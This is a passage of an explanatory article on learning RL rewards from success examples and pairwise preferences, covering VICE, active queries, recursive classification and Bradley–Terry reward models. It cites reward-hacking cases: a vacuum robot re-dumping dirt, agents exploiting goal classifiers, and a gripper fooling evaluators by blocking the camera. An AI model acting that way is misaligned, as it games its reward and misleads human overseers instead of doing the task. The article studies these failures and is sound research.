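# Learning Rewards from Examples of Success or from Pairwise Preferences

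## What does a person give the agent in each method?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent tries something, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Atari games keep score and board games have a winner, but for most other tasks somebody has to supply the score, and it is hard to write a formula for it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn the score from people. A person can show the agent what the finished task looks like, watch two short pieces of behaviour and pick the better one, or perform the whole task while the agent records it.

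### States, actions, rewards

For a robot arm, the *state* at each moment includes the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects on the table. The agent takes an *action*, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left, and the arm ends up in a new state. Often the agent has only a camera image, which is an observation of the state rather than the state itself, but work on robots that learn from images mostly treats the two as the same. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting that network.

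The *reward* is the number the agent receives after taking action $a$ in state $s$, written $R(s,a)$. An agent that maximised only the next reward would be short-sighted, so it aims at the *return*, which adds up all the rewards to come and counts later ones for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $t$ counts time steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives in a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average return. The environment fixes the states, the actions and how one state leads to the next. The task's designer has to craft the reward, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward is wrong, nothing else in the setup will correct it.

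### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for picking up dirt, dumps the dirt on the floor and picks it up again, over and over. If each bit of dirt earns a reward of 1 and the floor has twenty bits, an ordinary cleaner earns a total of 20. The dumping robot keeps earning for as long as it runs, so dumping is the better policy by the formula above.

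The natural fix is to reward the robot for a clean room instead. This requires a way to judge from the robot's own sensors whether the room is clean, because the environment doesn't provide that signal.

Writing a reward by hand is hard for any task that a robot sees through a camera. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a robot arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster from colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. Someone writing the reward by hand would need a way to tell from the roughly 21,000 numbers in each image whether the mug is on the coaster. Engineers get around this with extra equipment. Singh and colleagues list thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion capture for tracking objects, and accelerometers for detecting whether a door is open. Each new task needs its own instruments, and a robot that depends on them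 can't learn where they aren't installed.

A reward that is easy to measure can fail to capture the task. In another task, draping a cloth over a box, Singh and colleagues rewarded the agent for bringing the gripper close to a target position. The gripper went straight to the target without draping the cloth over the box.

Sometimes a person can write a formula for the reward, but it produces a poor result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips, and wrote that it was unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for such behaviour. OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), includes a hand-written reward that works. Its few lines of code multiply the robot's backward roll by a factor with terms for height, motor activity and backward sliding.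 The code took two hours to write, and OpenAI found the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one Hopper learned from human judgements. That assessment comes from the people who built the competing method and rests on one pair of animations, but it is plausible because no term in the code measures elegance.

In short experiments, a person can supply the rewards live. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that had to put a mug on a plate. The setup could not track the objects automatically, so for one of the algorithms being compared, an operator typed in the reward during training. Christiano and colleagues note that this is impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The alternative is to collect a limited amount of human data and fit a *reward model* to it, a learned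 function that assigns a reward to states, or to states and actions. The agent can then train on the model's rewards for as long as necessary.

### Three kinds of data, two tasks

The mug and the backflip are useful to keep side by side, because they make very different demands on the person.

| Kind of data | The person must be able to | Mug on a coaster | Backflip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success examples | produce the outcome, by any means | photographs of the mug standing on the coaster | still frames of the robot in mid-flip or just after landing |
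| Pairwise preferences | recognise the better of two attempts | two clips of the arm at work, and a choice of the one that gets further with the mug | two clips of the robot hopping and falling, and a choice of the one closer to a backflip |
| Demonstrations | perform the task | recordings of a person steering the arm from start to finish | recordings of a person driving the robot's joints through a complete flip |

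A *success example* is a state or image that shows the task done, without the actions that led there. In the mug task, the person puts the mug on the coaster by hand, takes a picture, shifts things a little and takes another. Singh and colleagues used 80 such images and defined success as the mug being completely within the coaster. The person doesn't need to know how a robot arm would get it there. A *goal classifier*, a model that learns to distinguish these images from images of other states, then supplies the reward.

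Together, the examples describe a condition that no single picture could. In another of Singh and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to slide a book into any free slot on a shelf, and the examples showed books in different slots. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot. With a single goal picture, it would have headed for the slot in that picture every time.

Success examples leave out everything before the end of the task. *RoboColosseum* (2026), an evaluation of robots on everyday tasks, grades its own mug-and-coaster task in steps. The scale starts at no meaningful progress and rises as the robot lifts the mug, brings it over the coaster, sets it down partly supported and releases it fully supported. Success photographs show only the top grade. The omission is worse for the backflip, because a still frame of Hopper upright after landing looks much like a frame of Hopper that never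 jumped.

A *pairwise preference* is a person's judgement of which of two *segments* is better. A segment is a short run of successive states and actions, which the person sees as a video clip. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds, and the rater could choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". Hired raters received instructions to "select the one in which better things happen", plus a line or two about each task. For ordinary hopping, the robot's centre should move to the right, and height broke ties. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The backflip needed 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied themselves in under an hour, without having to know which joint should push when.

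Evaluators still had to see what the agent was doing, and they can misjudge it. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, and evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. For much the same reason, people rating Atari games had to play each game for five minutes before they started.

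Singh and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that all the attempts may be equally bad early in training. If an untrained robot arm doesn't touch the mug in either clip, the rater can call a tie, but a long run of ties gives the agent little information about the task. For this task, a photograph of the finished state shows the agent the goal sooner.

A *demonstration* is a full sequence of states, usually with the actions, in which someone performs the task. For the mug on the plate, *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* used 15 episodes that a person drove from a keyboard, with 1,802 transitions in total, or about 120 single steps per episode. The other common way is to take hold of the arm and move it through the motion. Either way, the person has to do the task with the robot's body, which Singh and colleagues call non-intuitive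 for most people. This is a nuisance with a mug but nearly hopeless with Hopper, because nobody has practised doing a backflip on one leg by sending commands to simulated motors. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) observe that an expert can hardly write a reward for a robot swarm or demonstrate the behaviour, but can often still rank what the swarm does.

Demonstrations carry the most information of the three kinds of data. The last frame of a successful demonstration is a success example, and pairing a good run with a failed one gives a preference. A person who can demonstrate a task can therefore usually supply the other two kinds of data, but a person who can supply those may not be able to demonstrate the task.

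Demonstrations can also be used without a reward, by training the agent to copy the actions in them, which is called imitation learning. With a reward, though, the agent can keep improving through practice without more demonstrations. Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of course slides, describes a 2023 robotics project that started from 50 demonstrations. Direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time. The success rate was 62% for a policy that also practised by reinforcement learning, using a reward from a goal classifier that took the demonstrations' final frames as examples of success.

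The choice of data matters more when a task is much harder to do than to judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. It makes an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be no easier than finding it. Nearly anyone can place the mug, judge the result and, with some patience, steer a robot arm through the task. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to perform or to steer an agent through.

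People can also give other signals, such as numerical ratings or a command to stop. *MAVRL* (2026) compares several types of signal in a small grid world. Demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's path but left it uncertain in large regions elsewhere. Preferences gave information about more of the grid but could make the learned reward too high for intermediate states that the agent often passed through. Ratings showed where the goal was but little about the area around it, while stop signals mostly showed what to avoid. A grid world is much simpler than a robot's environment, but the pattern is consistent with the information each signal contains.

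### A short history

In the earliest method, a person gives the agent demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which is to extract the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. They saw that many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal, and much later work on IRL deals with how to choose among them.

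Researchers began using preferences about a decade later, for tasks that nobody could demonstrate. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot show a candidate policy to an expert, who ranked it against earlier ones. The robot used the rankings to estimate how good a policy was, then built new candidates for the expert to rank. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked the expert to compare pairs of short runs from the same starting state instead of whole policies, which they thought would be easier for a person. Their experiments used a programmed expert in place of a person.

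In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also used short clips, but the clips no longer had to start from the same state, and real people compared them. They trained neural networks on the answers, using the Bradley–Terry model (an old statistical model of paired comparisons) to relate preferences to rewards. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, using less than ten times as much human time. Developers later used this kind of preference data to train language models such as InstructGPT.

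Learning from success examples became its own line of research around 2018. Roboticists had already trained classifiers to recognise success, but Fu and colleagues showed how to learn from examples of outcomes using the same mathematics as IRL. They used between 500 and 10,000 success states per task. A year later, Singh and colleagues reduced this to 80 images, plus a few dozen yes-or-no questions to the user during training.

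Leike and colleagues listed trajectory preferences, goal state examples and demonstrations together in 2018, and Yu and colleagues similarly divide reward learning into learning from demonstrations, goals and preferences in their 2025 survey. Their "goals" category mostly covers methods in which the designer names one target state and rewards the agent for getting closer to it, whereas a set of success examples can describe many acceptable end states.

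All three are in current use, often in combination. *PAKT* (2026) trains real robots on assembly work such as inserting pegs and memory modules, using a separate success classifier for each task to provide the reward. *VE2VF* (2026) also uses a success classifier, on the grounds that hand-shaped rewards take too long to design for every task, and adds human demonstrations and corrections to speed up learning. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a single reward model for robots on progress through expert demonstrations, comparisons between pairs of attempts, and labels that mark the moment of success. The training data include more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The preferences come from rules rather than human judgments. For instance, an expert's run is preferred to a failed one, and a video played forwards is preferred to the same video with a stretch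 of it rewound.

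## How do success examples become a reward?

An agent needs a numerical reward for every state it passes through, but eighty photographs of a mug on a coaster show none of the thousands of states in which the mug is nowhere near the coaster. The usual solution is to train a goal classifier on the photographs and use its output as the reward. The simplest way of doing this tends to fail, and later methods differ mostly in how they fix the problem.

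### The simplest goal classifier

Stanford's course slides explain the method with a robot that has to put a pencil case behind a notebook. A person collects images in which the pencil case is behind the notebook (the positives) and images in which it isn't (the *negatives*). A neural network then learns to output a number near 1 for the positives and near 0 for the negatives. For a state $s$ with label $y$, where $y$ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

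$$-\,y\log g(s)-(1-y)\log\big(1-g(s)\big)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the network's output. The loss is close to zero when the output matches the label, and it grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer. After training, $g(s)$ serves as an estimate of the probability that $s$ is a success. The designer freezes the network, and the agent starts reinforcement learning with the reward

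$$r(s)=\log p(\text{success}\mid s)$$

The agent receives a reward of about −0.01 in a state with a success probability of 0.99, −0.69 in one with 0.5, and −4.6 in one with 0.01. Every reward is negative, so the agent does best by quickly reaching states with a high success probability and staying there.

There are two reasons to use the logarithm. First, Fu and colleagues treat a reward as the log-probability that some event happens, so adding rewards over time amounts to multiplying probabilities. Second, an improvement from 0.0001 to 0.01 raises the probability by only about 0.01 but raises its logarithm by 4.6, which gives an agent early in training something to learn from. Singh and colleagues note that the log-probability often rises smoothly as the agent approaches the goal.

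The positives are easy to choose, because the person knows what success looks like. The negatives should represent everything else that could happen, and it isn't obvious where to get them. In their version of this simple method, Fu and colleagues let an untrained policy act at random and used the states it visited as negatives, with as many negatives as success examples.

### Classifier exploitation

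An arm that moves at random stays mostly near its starting position and seldom touches the mug. Suppose the gripper happens to be beside the coaster in all the success photographs, and the random arm hardly ever gets there. The network can then classify every training image correctly by checking where the gripper is, and nothing in the training data distinguishes this rule from the intended one. An agent trained on a reward based on this rule would move its gripper beside the coaster, leave the mug where it was, and collect nearly the maximum reward.

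*Classifier exploitation* occurs when the agent reaches states that the goal classifier wrongly scores as successes. Such errors are much more serious here than in ordinary image recognition. A network that mislabels one image in a thousand is good enough for sorting photographs, but a reinforcement learning agent searches for whatever scores highest, so it can end up spending all its time in the rare states that the classifier gets wrong. Giving a few real successes low scores does less damage, because the agent can still aim for the others.

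Singh and colleagues write that how much a policy exploits the classifier depends strongly on the negative examples, and that a designer can rule out exploitation only with negative examples that cover the entire state space. Nobody can collect such a set for camera images. In their experiments on a real robot arm, a policy trained on a frozen classifier failed all ten trials of each of three tasks.

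### Visited states as negatives

Fu and colleagues' method, known as VICE after the initials of the paper's title, keeps training the classifier while the agent learns. The loop has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the states and actions.
2. The classifier trains to tell the success examples from these new records.
3. The agent updates its policy, using the retrained classifier as the reward.
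4. The loop starts again with the updated policy.

If the agent parks its gripper beside the coaster, the next round of training includes many images of a parked gripper labeled 0. The score of that position drops, and the agent has to try something else. The designer doesn't have to guess which wrong states the agent might find, because the agent supplies them during training.

The classifier in VICE, called a discriminator, has a particular form:

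$$D_\theta(s,a)=\frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The function $p_\theta$ is a neural network with weights $\theta$. The term $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, which the program can calculate exactly, so only $p_\theta$ has to be learned. The agent's reward is $\log D_\theta-\log(1-D_\theta)$. Since $1-D_\theta$ equals $\pi/(p_\theta+\pi)$, the reward simplifies to

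$$\log p_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The first term is high where success is likely. The second is high for actions the policy rarely takes, which encourages the agent to keep trying alternatives. If $p_\theta$ is 0.6 and the policy picks the action with probability 0.2, the discriminator outputs 0.75 and the reward is 1.10. Once the policy's probability of picking it rises to 0.6, the output is 0.5 and the reward is 0.

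The formula includes $\pi$ because a plain classifier would have to represent both how successful a state is and how the policy currently behaves, and it would be out of date after every policy update. In VICE, the known term $\pi$ accounts for the policy's choice of action, so $p_\theta$ can converge to the probability of success.

Stanford's slides compare this kind of training to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In both cases, the two halves of the system keep changing in response to each other, which can make training unstable. The slides stress the need to regularise the classifier, which means stopping it from fitting its training data too closely.

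Fu and colleagues compared VICE with the frozen classifier on three simulated tasks. In the maze task, a point had to reach a goal using only an overhead image. In the ant task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. In the pusher task, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target, using images and its joint positions and velocities. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five trials, with the spread in parentheses. Each cell has two results because the experiments used two versions of the objective, success at every time step and success at least once.

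| Task | Success states supplied | Frozen classifier | VICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 (0.29) and 0.37 (0.21) | 0.20 (0.19) and 0.23 (0.15) |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 (0.75) and 3.93 (1.56) | 0.64 (0.32) and 0.62 (0.55) |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 (0.01) and 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) and 0.11 (0.01) |

The difference is most striking for the ant. With VICE, it covered most of the distance to the goal, while with the frozen classifier it finished either barely closer than it had started or farther away. The pusher result is just as clear. VICE left less than half the distance that the frozen classifier did, with almost no variation between trials. In the maze, the two methods' results overlap too much for five trials to establish a difference. On the ant and pusher tasks, VICE even finished closer to the goal than an agent that received the true success signal.

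The frozen classifier in this comparison had only random behaviour as its negatives, which is about the least informative choice available. VICE beat this classifier, but the experiment didn't test a frozen classifier with carefully chosen negatives. Robot experiments in 2024 gave rather different results.

### When the visited states are real successes

VICE has an apparent flaw. As the agent improves, it starts putting the mug on the coaster, and the training loop labels those states as negatives too. The classifier then trains on nearly identical images with opposite labels.

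Stanford's slides raise this problem and give a common answer, that the classifier will output at least 0.5 for successful states as long as each training batch contains as many positives as negatives. This is true only under a condition that the slides omit.

Let $p_+(s)$ be the density of state $s$ among the positives, and $p_-(s)$ its density among the negatives. If there are only finitely many states, these are simply the fractions of each set that show state $s$. With balanced batches, the average loss at $s$ is proportional to

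$$-\,p_+(s)\log D(s)-p_-(s)\log\big(1-D(s)\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(s)$ to zero gives $p_+/D=p_-/(1-D)$, so the best possible classifier outputs

$$D(s)=\frac{p_+(s)}{p_+(s)+p_-(s)}$$

Now suppose that the photographs show the mug in five positions on the coaster, all equally often. Each position makes up 0.2 of the positives. The score of any one position depends on how much of its time the agent spends there:

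| Fraction of positives | Fraction of the agent's states | Best classifier's output | Logarithm of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The output falls below 0.5 when a position is more common among the agent's states than among the photographs. An agent that has found one reliable way to place the mug, and keeps it in that position 80% of the time, gets a score of 0.2 for a good result. The assurance holds if the agent's successes are spread over the five positions in the same proportions as the photographs. Even if the agent spent all its time in success states, it would then spend 20% of its time in each position, and the score would be exactly 0.5.

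The harm from this low score depends on how other states score. A real failure never appears among the positives, so the best classifier gives it 0, which is still lower than the score for the crowded position. But the four positions that the agent neglects score close to 1, so the reward pulls the agent away from the placement it has mastered and towards others that may be harder to reach. A real network, trained imperfectly on limited data, may also score some unfamiliar failure above the crowded position's 0.2, which would give the agent an incentive to leave success states altogether.

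The term $\pi(a\mid s)$ in VICE doesn't solve this, because it corrects for how often the policy chooses an action in a given state but not for how often the policy reaches that state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this biases their negatives. Their derivation assumes that states are spread uniformly, but the actual negatives come from the states the policy visits.

In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) observed behaviour consistent with this effect in their own method. Their agent moved around a flat surface with two groups of success states, one closer than the other. When the training data covered the surface uniformly, the agent went straight to the closer group. When they kept adding data from the agent's current policy, it visited both. They attribute this to frequent visits to one group lowering the classifier's score there.

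They see this as an advantage because an agent that reaches many of the success examples will still succeed if some of them are mislabelled. That is a good argument when the examples are unreliable, but a robot that only has to put a mug down somewhere on a coaster gains nothing from visiting every acceptable position.

### Asking about the highest-scoring state

VICE was hard to use on a physical robot. It discarded experience from earlier policies, so it needed millions of steps. It also needed large sets of success examples, and each example had to include an action, which a photograph doesn't contain.

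Singh and colleagues dealt with the wasted experience by storing everything the robot did in a replay buffer. They trained both the policy and the classifier on samples from this buffer, using the sampled states as the classifier's negative examples. The success photographs had no actions, so they paired each one with an action drawn from the current policy. To reduce the number of photographs needed, at fixed intervals they had the robot show the user one image from its recent experience and ask whether the task was done. They call the combined method VICE-RAQ, where RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries.

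The choice of image matters because the user will answer only a few dozen questions. Singh and colleagues asked about the state with the highest score since the last question. They found that asking about the case where the classifier is least certain worked poorly, although this is the standard advice in active learning, the field that studies which examples to have labelled.

Their reasoning is that the classifier doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it doesn't give high scores to failures, because the agent can exploit those errors. Such errors can occur only at high-scoring states, which are also where the agent is heading. Negative examples are easy to collect, so a question about a state the classifier is unsure of will often produce one more failure of a kind it could have learned from without the question.

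Singh and colleagues also tested the questions without VICE, under the name RAQ. In RAQ, a "no" adds a new negative example and can directly identify a state the policy is exploiting. In VICE-RAQ, every visited state is already available as a negative, so only a "yes" changes the data, by adding the image to the success examples.

This partly offsets the crowding problem, because the questions add positives where the agent's own successes have been accumulating as negatives. In the mug task, the 80 photographs include 16 for each of the five imagined positions. If the robot asked 25 questions, all about its favourite position, and the user answered "yes" every time, that position's share of the positives would rise from 0.2 to 41 out of 105, or about 0.39. With the agent there 80% of the time, the position's score would rise from 0.2 to about 0.33.

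On the real robot, the mug task took about 90 minutes of practice and 25 questions, draping a cloth over a box took 4 hours and 50 questions, and placing a book on a shelf took 3 hours and 75 questions. Singh and colleagues then tested each trained policy ten times:

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ (questions only) | VICE (visited states only) | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
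| Draping a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Placing a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The frozen classifier fails on all three tasks, and either asking questions or using visited states is enough to fix the cloth task. The other two results are harder to interpret. Asking questions helped more than using visited states on the mug task but less on the book task. RAQ had only 75 answers to learn from in about 19,000 steps on the book task, which may explain why it failed there, but it had even fewer answers on the mug task.

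Luck may also explain part of the pattern. In simulation, Singh and colleagues trained each method five times from different random starting points, and RAQ and VICE often succeeded in some runs and failed in others on the same task. VICE-RAQ was much more consistent, with nearly 100% success at opening a cabinet door in all five runs. The evidence for combining RAQ and VICE is therefore stronger than the evidence for preferring one to the other.

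A single goal image would not have been enough for the book task. A reward based on a goal image measures how far the current state is from that image, so a book in a different slot counts as a failure even if that slot was free.

Training across tasks can further reduce the number of examples needed. Singh and colleagues trained a new classifier from scratch for each task, which they list as a limitation. Few-shot goal inference, an approach from 2018, first trains the classifier on many tasks so that it can recognise success in a new one from a few images. Its developers tested it on rope manipulation and navigation in simulation, and on arranging objects with a real robot.

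### Learning future success without a separate reward

In the methods described so far, a classifier scores the current state, and a separate reinforcement learning algorithm learns to reach states with good scores. Most such algorithms do this by learning a *value function*, which estimates the return the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. Eysenbach and colleagues skip the intermediate reward and learn a value function directly from the success examples, a method they call recursive classification of examples.

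Their classifier $C(s,a)$ answers a question about the future. It separates the state–action pairs that lead to success later on from state–action pairs in general. They weight the two groups so that the ratio $C/(1-C)$ equals the probability of success at a future moment, with nearer moments counting for more. This ratio satisfies the equation

$$\frac{C(s_t,a_t)}{1-C(s_t,a_t)}=(1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}{1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}\right]$$

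The event $e_t=1$ means that the task is solved at time $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible next states and the policy's next actions. This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the value of the next state. The first term is usually the reward, but here it is $(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the current state solves the task.

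If the task is certainly solved in the current state and remains solved, the ratio is 1 and $C$ is 0.5, the highest value it should reach. If the agent is certain to reach such a state in a hundred steps, the ratio is about 0.37 with $\gamma=0.99$.

The probability $p(e_t=1\mid s_t)$ is unknown, and the method never calculates it. The success examples are by definition states in which the task is solved, so training on them has the same effect, on average, as training on all states, each weighted by its probability of success. This equivalence depends on an assumption about how often the person who supplied the examples visited each state.

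In practice, the classifier trains on two kinds of data. A success example gets the label 1 and a small weight, $1-\gamma$. For an ordinary step from the agent's experience, the program first calculates $w$, the ratio $C/(1-C)$ at the next state, and then sets the label to

$$\frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}$$

If the next state has $C=0.3$, then $w$ is about 0.43 and the label is about 0.30. A state that leads to a high-scoring state therefore gets almost the same score, and high scores spread backwards from the success examples one step at a time. Unlike VICE, which labels every visited state 0, this method bases the label on the next state's score. The policy learns to choose actions with a high $C$.

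Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. Five tasks used a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, closing a box or moving an object into a bin. The other two were opening a door and hammering in a nail. The researchers measured results such as how far the drawer opened, and compared their method with VICE, several related methods, and SQIL, an imitation method that gives the success examples a reward of 1 and everything else a reward of 0.

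Recursive classification did best on all seven tasks. None of the other methods made any progress on bin picking or hammering. The next best method, SQIL, made progress only on the two easiest tasks. All the methods worked on a very simple reaching task, so broken code is a less likely explanation for the differences.

The margin is large, but some of it may come from differences in set-up. Recursive classification looked ten steps ahead as well as one when calculating its labels, and the SQIL runs did not. In a separate test, removing the ten-step look-ahead made recursive classification substantially worse at pushing an object and opening a drawer. VICE had fewer examples than in Fu and colleagues' experiments, and it could not make queries.

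The examples were also more helpful than casual photographs would be. In the pushing task, each example showed the gripper touching the object at its destination, so it showed where both the arm and the object should end up. For the door and hammer tasks, the examples came from the last 50 observations of human demonstrations.

With examples like these, the method sometimes needed very few. It did about as well with 20 examples for pushing, and with one for the drawer, as with more. It performed worse when the examples were states from the middle of expert demonstrations, as one would expect, since it treats every example as a finished task.

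In one image-based task, the object that the arm had to reach changed size between attempts, so the agent could never reproduce any of the example images. It still learned to reach the object. On image versions of the seven harder tasks, however, recursive classification and all the other methods failed. Eysenbach and colleagues also report that the classifier's outputs were good enough for choosing actions but too poorly calibrated to be read as probabilities of success.

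### Success classifiers and success labels on robots since 2024

The frozen classifier did badly in the experiments of 2018 and 2019, but it is back in use on real robots. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learned to insert memory modules into a motherboard, assemble an IKEA shelf, fit a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. For each task, an operator steered the robot by remote control to collect about 200 positive images and 1,000 negative ones, which usually took around five minutes. The classifier trained on these images was generally more than 95% accurate on test images. The agent received a positive reward when the classifier detected success and zero otherwise, with a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements.

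The trained policies succeeded in every trial of every task. Each task had 100 trials, except the complete shelf, which had 10. Policies trained by imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%, though for most tasks they had used a comparable number of human demonstrations and corrections. The trained policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6.

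This result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because the conditions were different. The negatives came from a person carrying out the task, so they included states close to success, where negative examples help a classifier most. When the classifier still made mistakes, Luo and colleagues applied VICE's repair by hand, collecting extra examples of those mistakes and training on them.

People also kept the agent away from unusual states. Each run typically started with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and for most tasks an operator took over whenever the robot got into trouble. This may have given the agent fewer chances to exploit the classifier's errors, but Luo and colleagues did not measure exploitation.

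Five minutes of labelled images were not enough by themselves. With neither demonstrations nor corrections from humans, the success rate was 0% on all three tasks tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 48% for inserting a memory module, 0% for assembling a car dashboard and 100% for flipping an object in a pan. An agent that gets a reward only on completion may never complete the task by accident, and then it has nothing to learn from, so these failures need not come from exploitation.

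The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses human judgement directly, without a success classifier. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. The robot attempts a task such as making an espresso, and afterwards the whole attempt gets one label, success or failure. The reward follows from the label:

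$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step, if the attempt succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large, so a failed attempt always gets a low total reward. In a successful attempt, the value at each step (the sum of the rewards still to come) is minus the number of steps remaining. If the robot finishes at step 500, the value at step 200 is −300.

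A second network learns to predict this number, rescaled to lie between −1 and 0, from the camera images. Its prediction rises as the robot makes progress and drops when the robot makes a mistake. The system compares these changes with a set threshold to mark each recorded action as better or worse. The model then trains on all the actions and their marks. When it runs, its input specifies the better kind of action.

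A single label for several minutes of behaviour was enough to improve a model that could already do the tasks fairly well. For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of practice, with 300 attempts per round on four robots and no human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. For making espresso and folding a more varied set of laundry, where some of the practice included corrections, the number of successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half.

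Changing the definition of success also changed the behaviour. In one experiment, a folded shirt counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up, and the shirt started in a position where the earlier model often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, again without corrections, the robot met the stricter standard 97% of the time.

Having people label whole attempts avoids classifier exploitation in its usual form, because people decide what counts as success and the agent has no learned classifier to exploit. Labels can also reflect events that a picture of the end result would miss, such as coffee spilled along the way and wiped up. However, people have to keep labelling for as long as the robot keeps practising. Amin and colleagues list this reliance on human labels as a limitation of their system, along with the need for people to step in when the robot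 goes wrong and to reset the scene between attempts.

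## How do pairwise preferences become a reward?

Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, so they needed human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's experience. Each judgement is only a choice between two clips, but the agent needs a numerical reward at every step.

### Three processes at once

The system consists of two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run side by side:

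1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recorded behaviour, and a person compares them.
3. The reward model trains on the person's answers.

The processes run asynchronously, so the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which had worked with changing rewards in earlier research.

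In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed clips of an untrained policy. Comparisons then became less frequent. When the agent had trained for twice as long, the rater answered about half as many per unit of time. The comparisons continued because an improving agent reaches states that the early clips don't show. In Pong, agents whose reward model had learned only from early clips sometimes kept a rally going endlessly without scoring.

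### The Bradley–Terry model

To connect choices with rewards, Christiano and colleagues assume that a person's choice depends on the total reward in each clip. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model, and let $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ be the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

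This is the Bradley–Terry model. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two sums, the formula simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, which depends only on their difference. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the model's rewards add up to 3 over the first clip and 1 over the second. The difference of 2 gives a predicted probability of 0.88 that the person prefers the first clip. Sums of 103 and 101 would give the same probability. Preferences therefore can't determine a constant added to every return, but *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that such a shift doesn't change which policy is best. Christiano and colleagues normalize the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

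The reward model trains by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the same loss that trains a goal classifier, over all the recorded comparisons:

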